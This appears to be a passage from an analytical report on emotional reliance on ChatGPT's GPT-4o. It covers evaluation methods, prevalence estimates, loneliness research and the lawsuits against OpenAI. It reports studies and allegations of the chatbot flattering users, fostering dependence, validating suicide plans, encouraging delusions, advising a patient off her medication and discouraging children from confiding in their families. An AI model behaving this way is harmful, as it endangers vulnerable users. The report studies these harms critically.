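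OpenAI could have continued the comparison after launch by keeping a randomly chosen 1% of users on the old version for three months. It could then have watched for slow effects without delaying the update for everyone else. This would not have stopped a harmful version from reaching the other 99%, but OpenAI could have learned whether a version that users liked in the first week was harming some of them by the twelfth. A developer that relies on learning from release needs some way to detect this.

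### Tests with simulated users

Researchers have tried to save time by replacing the human user with a second AI model. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues published such a test in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), two months before the April update. They looked for 14 kinds of human-like behaviour, such as expressing empathy, claiming personal experiences or validating the user's feelings.

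A model playing the user opened each conversation with one of 960 prompts, set in situations such as friendship or life coaching, and continued for five exchanges. Three other models judged the replies. The researchers tested the frozen August 2024 version of GPT-4o and three competitors. For most behaviours, more than half of first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test that stopped after one reply would often have missed them.

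All four models had similar profiles, with validation in more than half of their messages. The test therefore gave no sign that GPT-4o would inspire unusually strong attachment. Perhaps the attachment arose because of later updates, or because so many people used the model for so long, and not because of anything the August 2024 version did differently.

To check their method, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk with either a very human-like chatbot or a minimally human-like one. The automated scores matched people's impressions of how human the chatbots were. This is good evidence that the test measures what it is meant to measure, but a chatbot that seems human in one conversation is still far from being someone's closest confidant.

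*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests models with 368 prompts based partly on what users had said about their relationships with chatbots. It classifies responses as encouraging companionship, maintaining boundaries or doing neither. All the models tested encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries. Developers could use a test like this before release to compare a new version with the last one. It wouldn't measure how many users would be affected, because the researchers chose the prompts to bring out the behaviour.

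*CompanionSim* (2026) acknowledges that it has the same limit. It used one AI model to write both sides of each conversation, covering 16 kinds of behaviour in seven situations, and aimed for systematic coverage rather than a realistic mix. Simulated users also don't lose sleep or cancel dinner with a friend. A simulation can show what the chatbot would say to someone who did, but only if the tester thought to include such a person.

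OpenAI created a test set for emotional reliance with its October 2025 update to GPT-5, and the next month it made such tests a standard part of its safety review with GPT-5.1. The October test checks whether the model's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence, so it could catch a chatbot that tells users they need nobody else. But a chatbot that never says this could pass even if a user stops talking to other people.

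### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method that comes closer to real use. It takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often the new replies break a rule. Because the conversations are a random sample, the count is also a forecast of how often the new model will break that rule after release. OpenAI reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across the releases it studied.

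The forecast was worse for emotional reliance. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on the method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported how often models encouraged harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation. GPT-5.2 did so in 12.6 of every 100,000 replies. The researchers forecast that the rate would fall to 10.6 for its successor, GPT-5.4, but it rose to 32.1, about two and a half times the rate for GPT-5.2.

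A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, since the observed rate corresponds to about 225 replies in a sample of about 700,000. The forecast also had an advantage over a true pre-release test, because the researchers revised it after GPT-5.4 came out, but before looking at the results.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real product, which they expect to reduce. If those differences also explain this error, forecasts of emotional reliance may soon improve. Another possible cause is that the method replaces only one reply. If a new model invites more intimacy, the user may respond in kind, and the conversation may develop in ways that no conversation with the old model did. The researchers simulated several exchanges in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement, but they did not report separate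 results for emotional reliance.

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would measure only the model's replies, not what happened to users. For the April 2025 update, measuring replies would have been enough. OpenAI already had a huge stock of conversations with GPT-4o, including some from people in distress. If it had generated HH's replies to a few thousand of them and asked reviewers to look for undeserved praise, it would very probably have seen the problem before launch. OpenAI could not have collected those conversations without releasing GPT-4o, which supports its claim that it learns from releasing models. But the method also suggests that by April 2025 OpenAI could have used them to learn about HH without releasing the new version to everyone.

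Outside researchers generally cannot see users' private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. People who agree to publish their chats may also be less likely to confide in the chatbot, which would make such a collection least useful for studying emotional reliance.

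## How many users were attached, and whether it harmed them

On 27 October 2025, nearly twelve weeks after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

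| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that millions of people a week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. The total for those two rows is between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap completely, and 2.4 million, if they don't overlap at all.

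The figures for suicide and psychosis don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. As OpenAI also points out, any group of 800 million people will include many in crisis, whatever software they use. Users became attached to ChatGPT by using it, but the loneliness behind that attachment could have existed without it.

### What the 0.15% covers

The figure is closer to a count of emotional reliance than of attachment in general, because OpenAI tried to exclude healthy engagement, such as a novelist's love of ChatGPT's prose. It probably also leaves out some people who are emotionally reliant, such as a widower who has stopped calling his friends but never told ChatGPT.

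The share of messages gives a rough idea of how much of these users' conversation showed signs of attachment. If attached users send *k* times as many messages as the average user, and a fraction *f* of their messages show signs of attachment, then

0.15% × *k* × *f* = 0.03%, so *kf* = 0.2.

If attached users write as many messages as everyone else, one in five of their messages shows a sign of attachment. If they write five times as many, one in 25 does. This assumes that OpenAI used the same criteria to count users and messages, which it did not do for its suicide figures.

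The estimate covers ChatGPT as a whole after GPT-5 became the default. By then only paying users could choose GPT-4o, and OpenAI was already sending some of their sensitive conversations to other models. No comparable figure is known for the 451 days when GPT-4o was the default. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, found that most conversations were about everyday tasks, but that would be true whether 0.1% or 1% of users were attached.

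The share of attached users may have been higher under GPT-4o, because it flattered users more and some attached users may have left when they lost it. It may also have been lower, because bonds take months to form and people had had less time to form them. If the share was the same 0.15%, fewer people would have been attached in the spring of 2025: 750,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

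### Why rare signs are hard to count

Suppose that 0.15% of users really are attached, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 800 million users, it would correctly flag 1.08 million and wrongly flag nearly 8 million. The chance that a flagged user is really attached is

(0.9 × 0.0015) / (0.9 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985) ≈ 12%.

The detector wrongly flags only 1% of unattached users, but unattached users are so numerous that they make up most of the people it flags. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease. The company has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

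If OpenAI knew its detector's error rates, it could still estimate the true prevalence. Let *q* be the share of users flagged, *s* the share of real cases the detector finds and *e* the share of other users it flags by mistake. The true share is then

*p* = (*q* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

In the example, *q* is 1.134%, and the formula gives back 0.15%. But if *e* were 1.1% instead of 1%, the same *q* would mean that only 0.04% of users, or 300,000 people, were attached. If *e* were 0.9%, it would mean 0.26%, or 2.1 million people. Slight differences in how reviewers define attachment could shift the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point either way, so the estimate could vary by a factor of seven.

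OpenAI's real detector may be much better than this one, but OpenAI did not publish error rates with its estimates and warned that they might "change materially" as its methods improved. The 1.2 million figure is best read as a rough indication that the number was large. It does not show whether the number was rising or falling, and OpenAI cautioned that later measurements might not be comparable.

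### Later and outside figures

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the estimate. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, a Russian report that cites Bloomberg. The same 0.15% would now be 1.8 million people, but the share has probably changed because OpenAI has changed its models several times since 2025.

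OpenAI's newer figures mostly don't measure how many users are attached. In its 2026 research on forecasting, for example, the company counted replies that encouraged dependence rather than users who were dependent. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers talk with the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. Those teenagers may deserve attention, but some of them may be finishing an essay, and a lonely teenager could depend on the chatbot while using it for only ten minutes a night.

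Outside researchers can't count signs of attachment in private conversations, so they rely on surveys. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. That is 80 times OpenAI's share, but the figures don't conflict. The survey covered a different age group and different products, and asking a chatbot for support once is much more common than giving up friends for it.

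### Did GPT-4o have more empathy?

Many protesters said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six about companionship. In one, a lonely retiree grows dependent on the chatbot, and in another, a 17-year-old talks about self-harm.

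Each script had ten messages. The researchers ran every script five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, producing 2,100 replies in total. An AI model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, four of which are shown here.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Chance of differences this large if the models were really alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 11.5% |
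| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.1% |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | under 0.1% |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 6.2% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini hardly differed in empathy, but they did differ in safety. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing when someone was in danger, while GPT-4o was better at leaving medical questions to professionals. In the script about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

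GPT-4o did worse at some points than its averages suggest. Its score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies to the 17-year-old, and it missed the danger in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8 in that conversation. With the retiree, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply as signs of dependence built up, while GPT-5-mini's stayed near 10. The retiree result bears most directly on attachment, though it comes from five runs of one script.

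Keeman and Keeman suggest that people loved GPT-4o because its empathy was uneven. Its empathy scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, and users may have remembered its best moments and forgotten the rest. But o4-mini's scores varied even more, and no comparable movement campaigned to save it. They attribute this to o4-mini being mainly for developers, but it was also in ChatGPT's model menu. A simpler explanation is that users said "empathy" when they meant GPT-4o's jokes, praise or turns of phrase, which the test did not score separately.

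The study can't establish that the models were equally empathetic. All three scored close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to appear. The researchers reached GPT-4o through the API, so they probably did not test the version that the protesters used. They did not check the automated scores against human clinicians' judgment, and the first author's company owns the scoring tool. The scripted users sent the same messages whatever the chatbot replied, so they could not become attached to it.

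In October 2025, OpenAI reported a larger difference between the models. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed 507 responses to difficult conversations about emotional reliance and found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The company did not say how often GPT-4o gave such answers. Across the reviews as a whole, the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

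Much of that improvement may have come after August. In OpenAI's automated test of emotional reliance, the previous version of GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 50% of difficult conversations and the October version in 97%. The launch of GPT-5 alone may therefore have helped attached users less than the comparison with GPT-4o suggests. These tests also measure only what chatbots write, so they don't show whether the better replies helped users.

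### The evidence for comfort

Talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In experiments described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, people felt less lonely after talking with an AI companion than after watching YouTube, writing in a journal or using an AI assistant built for tasks. Talking with the companion helped about as much as talking with a human stranger. People seemed to benefit mainly because they felt heard.

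Because these comparisons were randomised, they are good evidence that the conversation itself brought relief. But a stranger is a low standard of comparison for someone who might otherwise have called a friend. In another study in the same review, people who texted daily with a randomly chosen human peer became less lonely than people who texted with a chatbot. That comparison slightly favoured the human peers, because they had met the participants briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

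The review also describes a six-week study in which college students who received a wellness companion app reported better well-being than those who did not. Some of the benefit may have come from receiving a new app and expecting it to help. A chatbot designed to support well-being may also affect people differently from one whose training rewarded replies that users liked.

The UK trial of warmer and colder chatbots, by contrast, found no discernible benefit after four weeks. This is compatible with the other experiments if each conversation makes people feel better for an hour or a day without changing how lonely their lives are. Such a short-lived effect would also explain how a user could sincerely say that GPT-4o helped every night while a questionnaire a month later showed no improvement.

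### A year of companionship

Studies that follow people for longer look less favourable. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk with fictional characters and other personas, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. The researchers measured how far chatbots had become part of users' daily lives, how much people used them for company and how much personal information they shared.

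People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers controlled for initial companionship use. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described some kind of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This suggests that people can gradually come to treat a tool as a companion, which matters for a general assistant such as ChatGPT. But these counts exclude the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, some of whom may have lost interest in the companionship.

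Heavier users at the start who kept up the habit had slightly lower well-being a year later, by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of earlier use. Apart from this, earlier use had no clear link with later well-being, so these results give no clear reason to expect that someone who talked with a chatbot a lot one autumn and then stopped would feel worse the next year.

Zhang and colleagues think that chatbots reduce well-being mainly by replacing time with other people. More intensive users at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an association of about −0.02 between chatbot use and well-being through reduced time with others. The direct association, which excludes that path, was larger at −0.06, though too uncertain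 to distinguish from zero. The claim that reduced time with others "mainly explained" the link is therefore stronger than these estimates justify.

The researchers also measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. As in the OpenAI and MIT trial, a change in someone's life could have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

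Yuan and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing the Reddit posts of people who used AI companions with those of similar people who did not. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) announced the result, and *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also summarises it. In interviews, users described emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations, but their posts showed increases in several kinds of distress. Matching people on their past posts removes some of the differences between them, but it can't account for a bereavement that led someone to download the app if they never mentioned it.

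### Who was already in distress

The people most likely to seek a chatbot's company were often worse off to begin with. Do and colleagues cite a study in which people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and those who did had lower well-being. If lonely people choose chatbots, chatbot users will be lonelier than average even when the chatbot has no effect on their loneliness or slightly reduces it.

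A chatbot can still harm people who were already lonely. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, particularly among people who already lack support. It also notes that effects vary a lot with age, attachment style and patterns of use. An average effect near zero could therefore include both users who were comforted and users who were harmed.

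The short experiments can identify a chatbot's effect, but few of their participants had a strong bond with it. The longer studies include people who did, but can't separate the chatbot's effect from whatever drew those people to it. None of this research followed people attached to the 2025 versions of GPT-4o, so it does not show how much of their distress the model caused.

OpenAI was in a better position to find out. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, each user's loneliness and personal history were the same the day after the switch as the day before. The company could have checked whether each user's conversations showed fewer signs of reliance after the switch, and compared accounts that had switched with those that had not yet done so. Grief over losing GPT-4o would have complicated the results in the first weeks, but less so after a month or two. No such analysis is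 known.

Therefore, nobody can tell how many of the 1.2 million people were harmed. If one in ten were worse off than they would have been without ChatGPT, that would be 120,000 people, and if half were, it would be 600,000. Some of the rest might be better off.

The available evidence also does not establish emotional dependence on a chatbot as a clinical disorder, according to *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist interviewed by Fortune (2026), attributes the tendency to form bonds to human evolution and notes that it extends to dogs. Strong feelings for a chatbot are not enough for a diagnosis. A clinician would also want to know whether the person was sleeping, working and spending time with other people.

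### The harm of losing a companion

Some of the distress around GPT-4o came from its removal. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people who lost an AI companion reported grief comparable to that of losing a person. These self-reports are reasonable evidence of grief but weaker evidence of lasting harm.

Do and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such losses. They listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or withdrew an AI companion, including OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. For 19 of these, they had enough data to compare Reddit posts from the 90 days before with those from the two weeks after. They used about 7.1 million posts and comments from forums about the companions.

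To allow for other events in the news, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant. For signs of distress such as anxiety, their model was roughly

log-odds of distress on day *t* = *a* + *bt* + (changes in the other forums) + *θD* + *ψDt*,

where *D* is 0 before the event and 1 from the day it happens. The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds that a post shows the sign. The coefficient *θ* measures the sudden jump when people lose the companion, and *ψ* measures how much the trend changes afterwards.

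| Sign in posts | Average jump in the odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +21% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +12% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1% to +25% |

The increase in suicidal expression is the most worrying of the three results and the least certain, because its interval includes zero. The researchers still report an increase because they estimated that a real decrease was very unlikely. The change is also small in absolute terms. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal language before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%.

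These increases may not last. The odds of stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend, and at that rate the initial jump would disappear in about 15 days. That estimate is uncertain too, and two weeks of posts can't show whether a minority stayed distressed for longer.

Events that took away part of the relationship did more damage than those that only changed its quality. They raised the odds of suicidal expression by about 46% more and the odds of loneliness by about 35% more. Do and colleagues put the removal of GPT-4o in the first group and the flattering April 2025 update in the second. But these figures are averages across many events, most of them on other services, not estimates for GPT-4o's users.

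The method has built-in problems. The researchers included an event only if users lost access to a companion or there was a documented negative reaction, and the second criterion makes distress more likely to appear in the results. A loss may also prompt upset people who usually only read to start posting. And software that looks for suicidal language may wrongly flag someone who writes that a company killed their companion. The study is good evidence that these forums became more distressed, but it can't show how many people became ill.

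The way a company withdraws a model probably affects how much the loss hurts users. Loneliness rose more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. Do and colleagues found no clear immediate benefit from advance notice, but they cite an experiment in which a warning reduced people's sense of loss, especially among the more attached. On this evidence, OpenAI had good reason to restore GPT-4o for a time in August 2025, although it did so only for paying users.

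*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper about mental health applications, says that for most people, distress at losing a chatbot may be an ordinary response to losing a source of support. It also warns that sudden withdrawal may be more dangerous in rare cases, such as when someone has a delusional attachment to the chatbot. The users GPT-4o was harming most may therefore also have been the ones OpenAI could least safely cut off suddenly.

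## What the lawsuits allege and what they can show

The lawsuits against OpenAI describe a small number of users in far more detail than any survey could, often drawing on months of their conversations with ChatGPT. Lawyers wrote them to win damages or court orders, so they chose the events that make OpenAI look most responsible. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether GPT-4o harmed anyone. The suits still bear on whether OpenAI caught the problem in time, because they give dates for the harms they allege.

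### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had taken his own life on 11 April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Malik, in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* summarises the parents' account, in which Adam first asked for help with homework, then began to open up about his life as the conversations became friendlier. His parents allege that ChatGPT was discussing suicide with him by January 2025 and later validated his plans. They also say OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, while the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times.

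In its answer, filed on 25 November, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Both sides took their numbers from the same conversations, and both could be right, but the totals don't show how ChatGPT replied when Adam was in most danger. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still continue a conversation it should have stopped.

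### Seven more suits and a shared theory

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, two groups that sue technology companies, filed seven more suits in California. Four concern people who died: Amaurie Lacey (aged 17), Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions.

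The lawyers then asked for one judge to manage these suits together with Raine. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026), dated 3 February, granted the petition and included four newer cases, for a total of twelve. The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. The order paused every case until a coordinating judge took over, including that of the Raines, who had sued ten weeks before the other seven plaintiffs.

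The eight original cases share three main claims:

- Defective design means that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous as OpenAI built it. This is a claim of strict liability, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they do have to prove that the defect caused the injury.
- Failure to warn means that OpenAI knew of a danger, or should have known, and did not tell users or their parents.
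- Negligence means that OpenAI did not take reasonable care, for example in testing the model before release.

In the petition to San Francisco Superior Court, the lawyers list the features they consider defective. ChatGPT remembered intimate details, had human-like mannerisms, affirmed users' emotions, pressed them to keep talking, and was available at any hour. The lawyers allege that OpenAI designed these features to create psychological dependency and that the features could replace human relationships. The dependency they describe is close to OpenAI's own definition of emotional reliance, but the lawyers allege that the company intended it.

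California juries can find a design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. That test would be hard to apply to GPT-4o, because the Keep4o campaigners wanted it back for some of the same features the plaintiffs say were harmful, such as its manner and its shared history with users. A jury would have to decide whether OpenAI could have kept what those users valued and removed what endangered others.

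OpenAI's system card helps the plaintiffs' failure-to-warn claims because the company described the risk of emotional reliance there, in a technical report that a teenager was unlikely to see.

*The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, found the petition helpful but cautioned that it is a partisan account. The petition also contains slips, such as giving Enneking's age as both 32 and 26. More importantly, the lawyers claim that all eight cases involve the same version of the product, but Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update of late April 2025. Evidence about that update therefore can't show what was wrong with the model he used.

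### Which suits concern emotional dependence

The table covers Raine, the November suits and the main private suits from June to October 2026. In several of these suits, dependence is part of the explanation for the harm, but no plaintiff in the table claims it as the only injury.

| Plaintiff or user | Filed | Model | Main subject of the suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | 26 August 2025 | GPT-4o | Dependence, and the response to a crisis |
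| Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking, Ceccanti | 6 November 2025 | GPT-4o | Delusion and suicide, with dependence as a cause |
| Madden, Brooks, Irwin | 6 November 2025 | GPT-4o | Delusion, with dependence as a cause |
| Carrier | 11 June 2026 | Unclear | The response to a crisis |
| Lines | 1 July 2026 | GPT-4o | Delusion during a manic episode |
| Habib | 14 October 2026 | Unclear, partly after GPT-4o's retirement | Harmful ideas about life and death |
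| Hill, Works | 14 October 2026 | Unclear | Psychosis, with dependence as a cause |
| Wan | 27 October 2026 | GPT-4o | Medical advice, with growing reliance |

The petition lists "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms in all eight of its cases, including Raine. That may help show that the cases belong together, but it blurs the difference between dependence and delusion, which matters for GPT-4o. People can depend on a chatbot without believing anything false, and someone in a manic episode can develop a delusion within days, without a long attachment.

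Carrier's suit shows how much a case's category can depend on who summarises it. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a claim that the chatbot's design led to the death. Washenko's (2026) *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* describes a claim that it did not do enough to prevent the death. A chatbot could fail to help someone in a crisis even if they had no particular bond with it.

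Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, sued over a delusion that lasted for weeks and ended in a suicide attempt. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reports his claim that he repeatedly told GPT-4o he was taking medication for the disorder, and that it encouraged his religious delusions anyway. He wants a court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically. Such a rule might have protected him, but one for emotional reliance would be much harder to write, because the conversations involved may be entirely ordinary.

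Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits in October, for Mathias Habib, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Hill and Works say months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are now recovering. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) attributes a fourth suit to the group, brought by James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him.

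*Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (LBCI, 2026) reports that Habib had used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years. His family says the trouble began in January 2026, when he started asking ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy. He died on 22 April. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so that model can't explain the last two months of his conversations. If the family is right about the cause, retiring GPT-4o did not remove the danger.

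The suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, contains the clearest sign of heavy use. Her parents say she exchanged 10,761 messages with ChatGPT in September 2025, or about 360 a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. They allege that GPT-4o's replies took the place of medical judgment and helped her give up her epilepsy medicine without a doctor's approval. The medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Dependence may explain why she trusted the advice, but the same advice could have been dangerous to a first-time user.

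### The suits by Florida and eight other states

Florida sued on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office names Altman personally as well as several OpenAI companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, the state accuses them of negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation, and wants a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance.

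On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They mainly accuse the company of telling the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to increase use and build dependency. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discouraged children from telling their families what they had told it. OpenAI has replied that it has safeguards and continues to strengthen them.

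The states coordinated the suits and share the same lawyers, and long passages are identical, so the suits are not eight separate investigations that reached the same result. They concern ChatGPT as a whole rather than GPT-4o in particular. Emotional dependence is only one complaint among many, alongside bad medical and tax advice, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that commit computer crimes.

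The state suits may produce better evidence about timing than the private suits do. A family has to show what caused one person's death, while a state that accuses a company of misleading the public focuses mainly on what the company said and what it knew at the time. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) note in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the states did not wait for federal rules on AI before using their own consumer laws.

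### The allegation of a one-week safety test

Florida alleges that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety evaluation into one week to launch the model before a competing Google product. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, similarly allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out and skipped necessary tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026).

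But according to OpenAI's system card, outside testers began work about ten weeks before the launch. The two accounts are compatible if the testers spent March and April on early versions and OpenAI left a week for its final checks on the model it released. Internal schedules could show whether that happened and whether anyone asked for more time.

Proof that the evaluation lasted one week would count heavily against OpenAI in a negligence case. It would be less relevant to attachment, which OpenAI's tests did not measure. For the wider argument about iterative deployment, who made the decision would matter more. If managers overruled safety staff to meet a competitor's date, then OpenAI was already willing to cut the time for caution a year before the April 2025 update.

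### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It says that he had suicidal thoughts before he used the chatbot, according to PC Gamer, and that any harm came at least partly from his misuse of it. The company points to its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and tell users not to rely on its answers as their only source of truth. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also says the Raines' complaint uses selective portions of his chats.

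The argument about earlier suicidal thoughts is serious because, if Adam was already in danger, his parents have to show that ChatGPT made his death more likely, and the conversations alone may not settle that. The argument about the terms of use is weaker. OpenAI described the use as "unforeseeable", but it had written a rule against that use, so it had foreseen it. Defence lawyers often plead several arguments in case one fails, so the inconsistency may not hurt OpenAI in court, but it makes it harder for the company to claim that only release could have revealed this danger.

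OpenAI's broadest defence is that ChatGPT isn't a product. It used this argument, among others, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI asked again for dismissal (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Those suits aren't about attachment, but if other courts accepted the argument, the claims that GPT-4o was defectively designed would probably fail, and families would have to rely on negligence or consumer law.

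In the newest cases, OpenAI has also stressed that it has discontinued the model. Its spokesperson called Wan's death heartbreaking and said that she had used a model since discontinued, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI made this statement to the press and had not yet answered in court. The statement supports the company's claim to have corrected the problem, but it also draws attention to how long that took, since GPT-4o was still answering Wan six months after OpenAI had first tried to remove it.

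Nelson's parents cite a California law that prevents AI companies from arguing in their defence that a chatbot caused harm autonomously. OpenAI can still dispute whether ChatGPT's replies caused a death.

### What judges have decided

Judges have so far ruled mainly on where and how the cases should proceed. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported on 4 August that Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs in the coordinated proceeding. By early December, no trial date or settlement in that proceeding was publicly known. OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court in July, and the state asked to have it sent back. The judge had not decided by late August.

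A ruling of 13 April 2026 shows how closely courts may have to examine causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and her estate sued in state court. OpenAI argued that the federal suit duplicated the state suit. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let both continue. He reasoned that whether the chatbot caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's that way. If one man's conversations raise two separate questions of causation, a ruling on one user will not settle much about another.

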